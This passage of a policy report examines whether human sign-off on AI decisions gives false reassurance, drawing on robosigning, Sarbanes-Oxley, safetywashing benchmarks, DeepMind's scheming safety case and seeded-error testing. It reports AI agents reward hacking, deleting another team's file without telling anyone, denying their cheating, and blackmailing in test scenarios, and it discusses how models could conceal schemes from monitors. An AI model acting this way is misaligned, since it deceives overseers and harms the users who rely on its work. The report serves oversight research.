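| --- | --- | --- |
| First experiment, 201 people | 70% | 55% |
| Repeat with more people | 72% | 63% (could be chance) |
| Repeat, stressing the tax's costs to households | 46% | 38% (could be chance) |
| New experiment, also stressing costs | 45% | 26% |
| Same, but with a nudge about pensions instead of energy | 44% | 44% |

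As the last row shows, a nudge on an unrelated problem did not reduce support for the tax, so it is unlikely that people simply disliked adopting two policies at once. The order of the questions also mattered. Among 641 graduates of a public policy school, over half of whom had held a job with influence on policy, 76 percent supported the tax if they decided on it first and 59 percent if they decided on the nudge first. In another of the experiments, a pension nudge reduced support for expanding social security from 59 to 41 percent. Considering the tax first did not reduce support for either nudge.

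In the final experiment, the researchers removed the effect. Support for the tax was 70 percent when people considered it first and 60 percent when they considered the nudge first, although that gap could be due to chance. Support was 72 percent when people learned that the nudge would do little to reduce total emissions, and 73 percent when they learned instead that the tax revenue could pay for cuts in other taxes. Neither message reduced support for the nudge.

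Participants in general had rated the nudge at least as effective as the tax, and the first message corrected this false assurance by describing the nudge accurately. But the nudge also reduced support for the tax among participants who knew that the tax was more effective, which suggests that people welcome a reason to avoid an expensive policy. A minister who settles for human sign-off may likewise know that it is a weak safeguard, and may want something to announce that costs less than a testing regime.

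Participants made these hypothetical choices within minutes, and the choices didn't affect anyone's energy bill. The direct repeat of the first experiment also found a drop of about 8 points instead of 15. Pooling the experiments gives a modest effect of 0.3 standard deviations, clearly more than chance would produce. Other research supports this result, including a finding that people support government climate action less after being reminded of their own efforts to save energy. Researchers could easily adapt the design to AI by offering people a demanding rule on testing, with or without a much less demanding rule on human approval.

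### Do weak AI rules lead to stronger ones?

Advocates of AI regulation disagree about whether to expect the same crowding out in their field. Their disagreement is about whether legislators who pass a weak rule will later pass a better one, whereas Laufer and colleagues modelled how much firms invest once a weak rule is in force. *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, a post on an effective altruism forum, sets out both sides. Its author wants an international ban on superintelligent AI until someone can prove it safe, and supports weaker rules in the meantime.

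A weak rule can get politicians used to regulating AI and create the monitoring that a stronger rule would need. Rules that make companies publish safety tests or that protect whistleblowers can also bring alarming behaviour to light. But weak rules may also cause "regulation fatigue", in which politicians ask, "we already have these rules in place, why do we need more?" The post gives examples of weak rules that were followed by stronger ones and of others that were not. The most rigorous research it cites is a 1983 meta-analysis of the "foot-in-the-door" effect, the idea that people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a large one. The results were mixed, and some went in the opposite direction.

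The post argues that supporting two American state bills, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, crowded out nothing because no stronger bill was competing with them. That is a fair reply to the charge that campaigners chose the wrong bill, but a weaker one to concerns about regulation fatigue, which would set in later, when a stronger bill is proposed and opponents point to the existing law.

A rule that requires only human approval is less useful as a first step than most of the weak rules in the post. Mandatory tests and incident reports produce evidence that can persuade people to go further. Approvals produce only signatures, so legislators will learn nothing about the system from five years of them unless someone records and studies the overrides. However, the post also expresses doubt that mandatory tests would catch the worst dangers, since a sufficiently capable AI could fool them. If so, replacing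 those tests with a sign-off rule would do less harm than replacing effective ones.

### Foreclosure papers that nobody read

In 23 American states and jurisdictions, a lender has to go to court to take a borrower's home. The main evidence is often an affidavit, a sworn statement of who owns the loan, whether the borrower is behind on payments and how much he owes. If nobody disputes the facts, the court can decide the case from the paperwork without hearing a witness. This makes sense if the person who swore to the figures has checked them.

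After the housing crash, many people who had signed foreclosure documents turned out not to have checked them. The HUD Office of Inspector General's *Bank of America Corporation Foreclosure and Claims Process Review* (2012) defines "robosigning" as signing documents automatically without verifying the facts. At Bank of America, the ten busiest signers each signed between 31,000 and 78,000 documents in two years. The higher figure is more than 150 every working day. One former employee described signing stacks 12 to 18 inches high without review. Quality control staff testified that they focused on whether the name and title stamps were straight and legible.

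The practice extended beyond one bank. The *Interagency Review of Foreclosure Policies and Practices* (Federal Reserve, OCC and OTS, 2011) examined 14 US mortgage servicers, the companies that collect payments and handle foreclosures. Together they covered more than two-thirds of the market. The review concluded that signers often had not checked the documents and did not know the facts they swore to.

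The same review found that, in about 2,800 sampled files, the borrowers were seriously behind on their payments and the servicers generally had the right to foreclose. Where the sums in an affidavit were wrong, the difference was typically under $500, and more than half of these errors did not hurt the borrower. A small number of foreclosures should not have gone ahead, for instance because the borrower had just filed for bankruptcy. However, the examiners did not check full payment histories, and they said their sample was too small for a reliable estimate of wrongful foreclosures. Signers who do not read the papers will miss any errors in them, but how much harm follows depends on how often the papers are wrong.

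The evidence of misplaced trust is much stronger. A Bank of America manager testified that she believed someone had verified the information because a vice president had told her so. In autumn 2010, HousingWire reported that Wells Fargo saw no need to review its affidavits because it audited them daily. In April 2011, the regulators reported weaknesses in quality control and auditing at all 14 servicers, including Wells Fargo. Bank of America announced that its review had found no problems, but that it would resubmit 102,000 affidavits.

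The review also found that many servicers did not investigate the law firms that handled their foreclosures, because investors had already put those firms on an approved list. Some assumed that the investors were monitoring the firms as well. Critics fear that AI sign-off will similarly lead people to assume that somebody else has done the checking. For the affidavits themselves, cost explains the lack of checking at least as well as false reassurance does. The servicers were short of staff and rewarded speed, so they might have checked just as little if the law had not required a signature.

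### Executives who certify accounts

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after frauds at Enron, WorldCom and other companies, requires a company's chief executive and chief financial officer to personally certify its financial reports. They face criminal penalties for certifying falsely. They can't check every invoice themselves, but unlike a clerk signing a stack of affidavits, they can order other people to check.

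Shortly before the act, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, ordered executives at about 950 large companies to certify their accounts. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, studied 688 of the companies and found no reaction in share prices, whether or not the executives certified. More than 95 percent certified on time, and the rest were already bankrupt or known to have accounting problems, so investors learned very little from the signatures.

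Banks were an exception. *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs* (Hirtle, 2003) found that certification raised the share prices of 40 bank holding companies by a total of roughly 0.85 to 1 percent, although the rise on the day of certification was statistically significant only for those that certified at least five days early. Outsiders struggle to value a bank's loans and trading positions, and the gains were larger at more opaque banks. People seem to find a signature more reassuring when they are less able to check what it certifies. That reassurance may have been justified, since analysts' forecasts of these banks' earnings also moved closer together over the next year.

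Research suggests that certification modestly improved company accounts. *The Sarbanes-Oxley act and mitigation of earnings management*, a dissertation, found that the SEC's order reduced earnings management, meaning accounting choices that make profits look better or steadier than they are, under one measure but not another. After the act, companies also became less likely to just meet or narrowly beat their earnings forecasts in three of the four quarters. Such narrow successes are a common sign of manipulated figures. The act changed much else at the same time, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the executives' signatures. But this evidence counts against the critics' third link, because more care over the accounts accompanied the signatures.

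Fear of prosecution may not be the reason. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Unflexed Muscle* (2025), a summary of research by Marc Steinberg and A.B. Steinberg, reports fewer than two dozen SEC actions over false certification from 2020 to 2024, compared with 583 enforcement actions of all kinds in fiscal 2024 alone. The SEC has never brought a case solely for negligent certification, and it usually targets executives of small companies. Executives may still worry about fraud charges, or about bad publicity if a statement they signed is found to be false.

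Another part of the act may have protected executives from blame. Section 404 requires companies to have outside experts review their internal financial controls, but it exempted companies with less than $75 million in publicly held shares. *The Certification Effect of New Legislation* (Pozner, Mohliver and Moore, 2022) compared companies above and below that threshold after they had to correct their published earnings.

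| Companies that corrected their earnings | Chief executives replaced before the act | Chief executives replaced after it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exempt from Section 404 | 1 of 6 | 8 of 17 |
| Covered by Section 404 | 6 of 27 | 8 of 34 |

Pozner and colleagues argue that the strict rule made covered companies look trustworthy, so they felt less pressure to dismiss anyone. After adjusting for differences such as company size and press coverage, they report that covered companies became 26 percent less likely to replace their chief executive. In the raw counts, however, the rate barely changed, from 22 to 24 percent, and the rise among exempt companies starts from a single dismissal. In earlier research on a broader group of companies, they found that the act made dismissals more likely. A safety rule could plausibly shield a company after a failure, but 84 companies is a small sample on which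 to base that claim.

### When false reassurance is likely

False reassurance seems most likely when people can see that a safeguard exists but not how well it works. Judges could see the signature on an affidavit but not the stack of affidavits it came from. In the climate experiments, one accurate sentence about the nudge's small effect restored support for the tax. AI sign-off usually meets this condition, because organisations advertise the human reviewer but rarely publish how often the reviewer catches errors. A hospital that tests a diagnostic tool together with its doctors on past cases is an exception.

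It also matters who is harmed when the safeguard fails. Helmet wearers risk injury themselves, so they have good reason to stay careful, whereas the servicers' errors harmed borrowers first. Sign-off on benefits, visas and insurance claims is closer to the foreclosure case, since a bad decision harms the applicant. A programmer who approves an AI agent's commands on her own computer is closer to the helmet wearer, although Anthropic's records of harm in real sessions suggest that having something to lose doesn't always make people attentive.

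The danger is even greater where the safeguard can formally replace a check, as an affidavit can replace a witness. Human sign-off on AI decisions can do this under New York City's hiring rules, but not for high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act.

Holding people personally responsible works poorly if they lack the power to fix the problem. Sarbanes-Oxley holds executives responsible, and they can demand better accounts. Most people who sign off on AI decisions cannot order tests of the system, just as Bank of America's signers could not reorganise its foreclosure department. The Home Office caseworkers who accept IPIC's recommendations are in much the same position, although the ministry still does its own yearly checks.

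## What AI developers claim from human review, and what they test

The companies that build AI systems can order tests of them, unlike the caseworkers and clerks who sign off on their decisions. If human sign-off weakens the incentive to check for alignment, signs of this may appear in developers' own documents. A developer might cite its human reviewers instead of test results, or drop a test because a person will see the output anyway.

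Some of these documents are partly advertising and can make a product look better than it is. Humanwashing is a form of safety-washing, which means presenting work or features as improving AI safety when they do little for it.

### Safety scores that track general ability

By 2022, people on online forums about AI risk were using the word "safetywashing", modelled on "greenwashing". The accusation was hard to check because people mostly decided what counted as safety research by argument. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), written mostly by researchers at the Center for AI Safety, used the word for something measurable, the presentation of a gain in general capability as a gain in safety. For example, a larger model can answer more factual questions, so it will score higher on a "truthfulness" test made up of them even if nobody has done anything to make it honest.

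Their method has three steps:

1. Collect the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as school mathematics, medical exam questions and common-sense reasoning.
2. Combine the 12 scores into one capability score per model, using the weighted combination along which the models differ most. This single number accounted for about 71 percent of the variation.
3. Rank the models by capability and by their result on a safety benchmark, and calculate how closely the two rankings agree. A correlation of 100 percent means the same order, and a negative one means that more capable models tend to be less safe.

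The tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another. A safety benchmark that correlates as strongly with them therefore measures much the same thing they do. Ren and colleagues call a correlation below 40 percent low.

| What the benchmark is supposed to test | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82% |
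| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81% |
| Alignment with human preferences | MT-Bench | 79% |
| Equal treatment of different groups in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33% |
| Refusing harmful requests despite known tricks | Human Jailbreaks | −31% |
| Not echoing the user's preferred answer | Sycophancy | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −88% |

Around half of the benchmarks were closely tied to capability. They included common tests of "alignment", on which a developer could improve its score just by training a bigger model. The sycophancy result is more worrying for anyone who relies on human review, because more capable models were more likely to repeat the answer the user preferred, and a reviewer is unlikely to reject an answer he agrees with.

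Ren and colleagues give several reasons for safetywashing. Companies want to look responsible, especially under public or regulatory pressure, researchers want grants, and work by well-known safety teams tends to count as safety work regardless of its content. As an example, they cite Google DeepMind, which reported results on one part of a bias test as a safety measure. The test's creators had included that part only for comparison, and scores on it had a 77 percent correlation with capability.

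A property can be valuable even if it correlates highly with capability. A hospital should want a truthful model even if the truthfulness came from extra computing power. The objection is to claiming credit for special safety work, and to assuming that overall risk falls as scores rise. The growth in capability that makes a model more truthful also gives it more knowledge that could help someone build a weapon.

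Later work suggests that the individual percentages are less reliable than they look. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models. In one, R-Judge, a model reads records of an agent's actions and labels each record safe or unsafe. Models' general knowledge correlated strongly (0.71) with a score that gave equal weight to safe and unsafe records. It correlated only weakly (0.16) with the share of safe records that a model labeled correctly, though that correlation had been 0.85 when the researchers had tested only nine models. Whether a benchmark seems to measure only capability can therefore depend on which score and which models researchers choose.

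Wang and colleagues also found that a model could outscore five of the 21 models tested on R-Judge's main measure by answering "unsafe" every time, without assessing any of the cases. In another test, fictional scenarios gave models a reason to blackmail someone or leak information. Models with more general knowledge tended to behave worse in these scenarios (−0.44), although they were better at completing retail tasks (+0.60). A buyer who chose a model for its task performance could easily have picked one of the less safe ones.

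*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that those labelled with the same capability ranked models in similar orders, while those labelled with the same safety concept did not. The safety tests may still be sound, since a concept like "safety" may have many unrelated parts. But a developer can choose among several respectable tests and publish the most favourable result. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation research, cautions against relying on benchmark results alone for assurance. Customers who can't make sense of conflicting scores may well find it easier to believe a promise that a person checks everything.

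### Telling users to check

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that the word "loop" helps make the phrase "human in the loop" persuasive. In robotics, the loop is a real circuit. Sensors send information to a controller, the controller sends instructions back to the machine, and a person at the controls can change what the machine does next. An official who approves an AI's recommendation to refuse a loan isn't part of such a circuit. In everyday speech, keeping a colleague "in the loop" only means telling her what is going on. The phrase can therefore suggest control when the person merely receives information.

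Some AI systems have a real loop, in which people correct the system's outputs during training and it learns from the corrections. Wilson and colleagues point out that this loop exists to improve the system and doesn't provide oversight of its decisions once it is in use.

When a system is said to have a human in the loop, they suggest asking whether the human takes part in training or in live decisions. If it is live decisions, they suggest also asking what effect the human is supposed to have and whether anyone has produced evidence of it. They conclude that if the human has no evident effect, the phrase is probably humanwashing.

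That is a good question to ask a salesperson, but it makes a harsh definition of humanwashing. A hospital whose radiologists catch nearly half of an AI's errors would fail the check if it had never measured this, even though its patients benefit. Wilson and colleagues also describe humanwashing as language meant to show a product in the best light, and missing evidence can't establish a company's intent. They argue from laws, earlier research and common usage, and they discuss the legal advantages of claiming that a human takes part, but they don't count how many developers make empty claims. It seems fairer to treat the check as a burden of proof, so that a developer gets no credit for having a reviewer until it can say what the reviewer achieves.

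AI developers' product messages and guidelines tell users to review claims, double-check for mistakes and prevent harm, but Mitchell and colleagues describe the means of doing so as "virtually absent". Even a basic question, such as why an agent changed its plan or picked one tool over another, can be impossible to answer in practice, because the relevant details may be spread over components that change or disappear.

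Users take shortcuts when they review an agent's work. Research that Mitchell and colleagues cite found that experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Published company frameworks don't help much to prevent this. Anthropic's emphasises instructions from the user at the start and questions from the agent along the way. Salesforce's and Amazon Web Services' frameworks discuss the roles a human can play, but not how hours in those roles affect people's attention.

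"Virtually absent" is a little strong. Programmers can read the changes an agent has made to a file, and Claude Code users reject many of the plans they see. Mitchell and colleagues argue from existing research, and their call for audits of whether products support the oversight they rely on suggests that few have been done. Still, it takes a developer almost no effort to warn users to check the output, and if a user then misses an error, the developer can say that it told her to check.

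### Human review inside a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. AI developers have begun to borrow the idea from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for its internal use of Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concerned scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend.

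The safety case doesn't try to show that the model is aligned. It argues that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming even if it were misaligned, roughly as follows:

1. The normal oversight of human employees is enough to stop all but the most skilled from causing severe harm.
2. A misaligned model under comparable oversight would therefore have to be as good at concealment as the most skilled humans, and would also need a basic understanding of its own situation.
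3. Tests indicate that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

The pass mark on a test of concealment depends on human review, so a model's score means little until somebody knows how good the overseers are at catching concealment. Suppose the test runs from 0 to 100, the best humans score 90, and the model scores 40. That score is reassuring if overseers would catch anyone who scores below 90, but worrying if they would catch only those who score below 30.

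*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review in which six people spent about four person-months on the published case. DeepMind had labelled the claim about human employees as resting on "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found no formal threat modelling, worked examples or data. The closest thing was a short paragraph asserting that oversight of employees had worked in the past. "Oversight is assumed, not evidenced," they wrote. They asked for evidence of how well human reviewers and monitoring systems perform under realistic conditions, including whether the human reviewers get tired and have enough context to recognise a problem.

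They also offered historical counterexamples. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 a bad software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Ordinary controls failed in both cases even though nobody was hiding anything.

The examples are a weaker reply to DeepMind than they seem. Barrett and colleagues define severe harm as losses above $1 billion or at least a hundred deaths, among other thresholds, and Knight Capital does not meet that definition. In other work, DeepMind reserves the term for incidents that "significantly harm humanity", and a day of crashed computers may not qualify. But DeepMind had the burden of showing that oversight works, and a couple of expensive accidents are enough to show that this can't be assumed.

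DeepMind had raised some of these doubts itself. It noted that oversight of AI could be weaker than oversight of employees, especially if people have to review large volumes of AI-written code, and that a developer might have economic reasons not to provide strong oversight. Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research, in which case no real decision depended on the untested assumption.

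This is still the clearest published example of human review used in place of evidence of alignment. The argument requires either proof that the model has the right goals or confidence that people would stop it if it had the wrong ones. DeepMind chose the second without measuring how well people would do this, so any false assurance concerned the overseers. Relying on people was reasonable in one respect, because nobody knows how to prove directly that such a model is aligned. It also gave DeepMind a reason to run more tests, because the argument required evidence about concealment.

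### Cheating rates behind the same promise

Two companies can make the same promise of human approval for models that behave very differently. In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched a public record of safety tests, which includes a measure of reward hacking, where an agent finds a shortcut that satisfies the scoring of a task without doing the job properly. An agent that does this is misaligned in the plain sense, because the user wanted the job done.

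For each of 20 models, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the full range. The last column below is a calculation that assumes a very good reviewer, one who catches 90 percent of the cheating.

| Model | Runs with cheating | Left after a reviewer who catches 90% |
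| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% | 1.4% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% | 1.9% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% | 6.3% |

On this test, more cheating would get through from Gemini 3.8 Flash with an excellent reviewer than from Claude Opus 5.5 with no reviewer. The reviewer would have to catch almost 99 percent of Gemini 3.8 Flash's cheating to bring it down to GPT-6.2 Astra's unreviewed rate. The people Anthropic tested on obviously dangerous commands caught about 14 percent of them. At that catch rate, cheating by Gemini 3.8 Flash would still get through in 54 percent of runs. A customer who knows only that a human approves the outputs doesn't know how often the model cheats,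 which is more important.

Cheating is also hard to see from the finished work. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, as Faisal describes it, an agent had to free up space in file storage shared by several software teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion. A manager who had asked for more space would see that the request had been met. Programmers who accept code because it passes its tests are even less able to detect cheating, since a reward-hacking agent passes the tests without doing the work.

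Asking an AI agent whether it cheated does not replace checking what it did. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks in 2026. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. The institute detected the cheating with another AI model that read the complete record of each agent's reasoning and actions. The institute warns that this monitor may have missed some cases, so its figures are minimum estimates. Someone who signs off on a finished result usually sees far less than the monitor did.

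Gray Swan's percentages are rates in a set of test scenarios, not estimates of how much of a company's daily work its agent will fake. The margins of error are also wide. The range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so its exact rank is uncertain, though the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be noise. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

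A low cheating rate also does not show that a model is aligned in general. Google's newest models were middling on cheating but among the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in material they read. It would be worth running Ren and colleagues' check on the cheating scores too, to see how closely they track capability.

With the best models, reviewers again have trouble staying alert to rare errors. Kasneci and Kasneci use "calibration debt" for the gap that opens when people come to rely on a system faster than independent evidence justifies. They note that severe failures may be too rare to correct this gap.

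### Whether developers test less because people review

Much of what leading developers publish suggests that human review has not replaced their alignment work. DeepMind published both its safety case and the tests behind it. Barrett and colleagues, whose criticism depended on that material, commend DeepMind for releasing it. Anthropic has produced reports on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work, and METR, an independent evaluator, has reviewed them. According to Faisal, Anthropic also published research in August 2026 showing that models which learned to cheat in training went on to develop more serious misalignment.

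Anthropic did some of this work while its own coding agent relied by default on user approval as a safeguard, and users approved nearly every request. OpenAI and Anthropic models also took the first seven places in Gray Swan's cheating test, so a developer can evidently use approval prompts heavily and still build comparatively honest agents.

Both companies also delayed model development in 2026. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It has since adopted safety cases and now requires a review before staff can use a new model, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and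 alignment. If the companies had thought human approval solved the problem, they would have had little reason to accept these delays. But OpenAI's pause followed a lapse in containment, so it is better evidence of concern about security than about alignment.

These examples show that developers can keep human approval and still do a good deal of alignment work, but they don't rule out that approval affects how much they do. Without approval prompts in its products, Anthropic might have delayed for the same six weeks, or for twelve. The companies that publish the most are also the most likely to look good in this kind of comparison.

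Some people in the field expect better alignment to replace human oversight, rather than the reverse. Developers who believe this should treat sign-off as a stopgap and keep investing in alignment. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated alignment that good, and that training models on people's preferences, a common alignment method, itself depends on human judgement. Users tend to prefer fluent, agreeable and confident answers, including ones that make them less sceptical. Training on those preferences without an independent check, like training on careless approvals, could make models less aligned even if the developer never cut any tests or researchers.

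None of these documents shows a developer reducing alignment work because humans review its outputs. DeepMind's safety case comes closest, since it relied on unmeasured oversight, but nothing suggests the company dropped a test as a result. This absence is only weak evidence against the critics, because a handful of public documents can't represent the whole industry, and a company that had made such a decision would be unlikely to disclose it in a safety report.

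Internal records would be much more informative. A launch review might show that a manager waived an alignment test because users approve every action, or that she demanded more tests for a product with no approval step. Budgets and staffing levels from before and after a company added human approval would also help. Records from smaller firms that build hiring or medical tools on other companies' models would be especially useful, because these firms can advertise a human in the loop as easily as OpenAI or Google can, and may never have tested the underlying model for alignment themselves.

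## Proposals to give credit only for human review that has been tested

Regulators could refuse to count human review as a safeguard until the organisation that relies on it has measured what the review achieves. They could do this without waiting for companies to open their internal records. These proposals differ mainly in what they would measure and what should happen when reviewers do badly. They could work alongside rules that make developers share liability, since better measurements would help courts divide it.

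### Making agencies prove that review works

Green would put the burden of proof on the public agency that wants to use an algorithm. He found no policy that required anyone to test how well people and an algorithm work together before an agency adopts the algorithm. Under his alternative, which he calls institutional oversight, an agency must justify its plan in writing and then get public approval.

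The written justification must establish whether the algorithm should be used in the decision at all. Green would ban some uses outright, such as facial recognition by the police, because he thinks greater accuracy would not make them acceptable. For other uses, the answer depends on how much individual judgement the decision requires and on whether the algorithm has passed rigorous, transparent tests on the task in question, with stronger evidence needed when the stakes are higher.

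| | Little need for individual judgement | Great need for individual judgement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm decides, with little or no human involvement | People decide, with help from the algorithm only if research shows a benefit |
| **Untrustworthy algorithm** | People decide, with help from the algorithm only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |

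If people would work with the algorithm, the agency also has to show that they can oversee it and that their oversight improves decisions. Green suggests starting with laboratory experiments on members of the public, which are quick and cheap, then repeating them with the caseworkers or judges who would use the tool. An agency that gets good results may adopt the tool, but it has to keep monitoring how staff use it, for instance by checking overrides for racial disparities.

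The agency then publishes its report and waits for the public or an elected body to approve it. Green's model for local government is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts. It requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology, after a public report and an open meeting. State and federal agencies could publish their plans for comment, as they already do with new regulations.

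Under this procedure, Wisconsin would have had to complete the missing validation study of COMPAS and then test whether judges made better decisions with the scores than without them.

Nobody had tried the whole procedure when Green proposed it, so its benefits are still a prediction. Laboratory tests may overstate how well reviewers catch errors, because the AI errs often in those tests. Public approval is also an imperfect safeguard, because surveys find that people accept AI much more readily when a doctor or official takes part. A city council might therefore approve any system with a reviewer unless the report prominently states what share of the AI's errors reviewers caught in testing.

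### Testing whether reviewers are able to review

Kasneci and Kasneci call nominal human involvement "fictional human oversight". In July 2026 they proposed that organisations stop relying on the statement that a human is in the loop and run "explicit tests of reviewing power" instead. These would check that reviewers have enough expertise, time, evidence and authority, and that their employer protects them when they disagree with the system. In practice, an organisation would have to provide:

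- a minimum amount of review time for safety-critical decisions;
- access to the primary evidence and to information about the model's origins;
- ways to override or escalate a decision, with records of how often reviewers use them;
- a named person responsible for the safety of the whole system;
- failure thresholds at which the organisation must stop a launch or withdraw the system.

Some of these are easy to verify but expensive to provide. If a proper review takes four minutes, the imaginary caseworker with 300 recommendations a day can review only 105 of them, and her agency needs almost three times as many caseworkers. An agency that won't pay for them shouldn't advertise its review as careful.

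Meeting all the conditions doesn't guarantee a good catch rate. The Greek teachers who reviewed unfair marks had the authority to change them and a list of the correct answers, yet about half of the error remained. Review time is also easy to fake, since a caseworker can leave a file open without reading it. But failing a condition is informative, because a reviewer who can't open the applicant's file won't catch an error that only the file would reveal.

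Kasneci and Kasneci want organisations to track results, including near misses, the quality of overrides and whether reviewers changed outcomes. The most useful of their indicators is the share of planted errors that reviewers find, because it directly measures how often reviewers catch errors. They don't test whether their recommended measures work together.

### Slipping known errors into the queue

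Yin and colleagues propose planting wrong outputs to keep reviewers attentive. An organisation can also use planted errors to measure the catch rate. In this seeded-error testing, it mixes them with ordinary outputs and counts how many the reviewers reject. Anthropic ran a one-off version when it replaced a permission request with a dangerous command.

Suppose an agency seeds 200 wrong recommendations over a month and its reviewers reject 30, a catch rate of 15 percent. The standard error is the square root of 0.15 × 0.85 / 200, or about 2.5 percentage points. The 95 percent margin of error is therefore about 5 points, so the true rate probably lies between 10 and 20 percent. By the break-even rule, a rise of about 18 percent in the AI's errors would cancel the benefit of this review. Given the margin of error, the break-even rise could be anywhere from 11 to 25 percent.

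Narrowing the margin to 2 points would take about 1,200 seeded errors. The results are also a poor measure of individual reviewers. If 20 reviewers receive ten errors each, one who catches a single error might have a true catch rate of almost zero or of more than 40 percent, so her manager shouldn't discipline her on that basis. If reviewers differ greatly from one another, the margin for the whole agency is also wider than the formula gives.

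The agency also needs to include outputs it knows are correct in the test, or a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. If the AI errs in 5 percent of 10,000 cases, reviewers who catch 15 percent of the errors but overturn 2 percent of the correct outputs fix 75 wrong decisions but make 190 correct ones wrong.

Airport security has long used this method, under the name of threat image projection. Software inserts pictures of guns, knives or bombs into X-ray images of passengers' bags, and then tells the screener whether the threat was fictional. Supervisors learn how often screeners catch the inserted threats, and screeners practise spotting objects they would otherwise almost never see. Authorities also send undercover testers through checkpoints with physical objects. In 2015, news reports revealed that testers from the US Department of Homeland Security had carried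 mock explosives or banned weapons through checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. The department reassigned the acting head of the airport security agency and ordered new training. A measured failure can evidently force an organisation to act, though this episode doesn't show how much safer the checkpoints became.

Planted errors can change the behaviour they are meant to measure. If an AI errs in 1 percent of 10,000 files, planting 200 more errors triples the number that reviewers encounter, which may make them more alert than usual. A one-month trial could therefore overstate how well they review files in the other eleven months. Planting errors all year avoids this problem. In both cases, the agency has to intercept every planted error that a reviewer approves, so that no real applicant receives a deliberately wrong refusal.

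A tester can place errors where ordinary review would never find them. For example, the New Zealand law firm's AI assistant might turn away a caller ten days before his deadline. The firm could send the assistant an invented enquiry of that kind and check whether any lawyer heard about it. To test for mistakes that look like good work, an organisation could ask a team of people, or another AI, to design flawed outputs that reviewers are likely to accept. Reviewers would probably catch few of them, but that catch rate would be better evidence of how they would do against a misaligned system than their catch rate for misspelt names.

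But test designers can only seed the kinds of errors they have thought of, and a system more capable than they are might hide its errors in ways they did not anticipate. Seeded errors are therefore more useful for detecting weak review than for confirming that review is strong.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah starts by having a doctor approve everything, then phases out that approval. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive legal requirements so that companies can test AI under supervision. In October 2026, the New York company Nolla Health announced a pilot in which its app issues first prescriptions for acne treatments. The app scans the patient's face from five angles and asks about medical history. It covers only mild to moderate acne and refers severe or complex cases to a doctor, according to *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions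 without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026).

Two earlier pilots cover prescription renewals, Doctronic's for 191 common drugs and Legion's for certain psychiatric drugs, such as antidepressants. Nolla's terms below come from ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), Legion's from a fact sheet by the Utah Office of AI Policy, and Doctronic's review stages from Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*.

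| Pilot | Doctors approve in advance | Doctors review afterwards | Later checks | Agreement with doctors needed to advance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nolla | First 100 patients, two doctors each | Up to 500 patients | 10% sample each month | 95% |
| Legion | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 | Random monthly sample | Over 98%, then over 99% |
| Doctronic | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 | Random sample | No figure given |

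Nolla also needs the state's written approval and a record free of serious adverse events before it can move on. Its doctors will continue to review every case that involves a side effect or that the app escalates.

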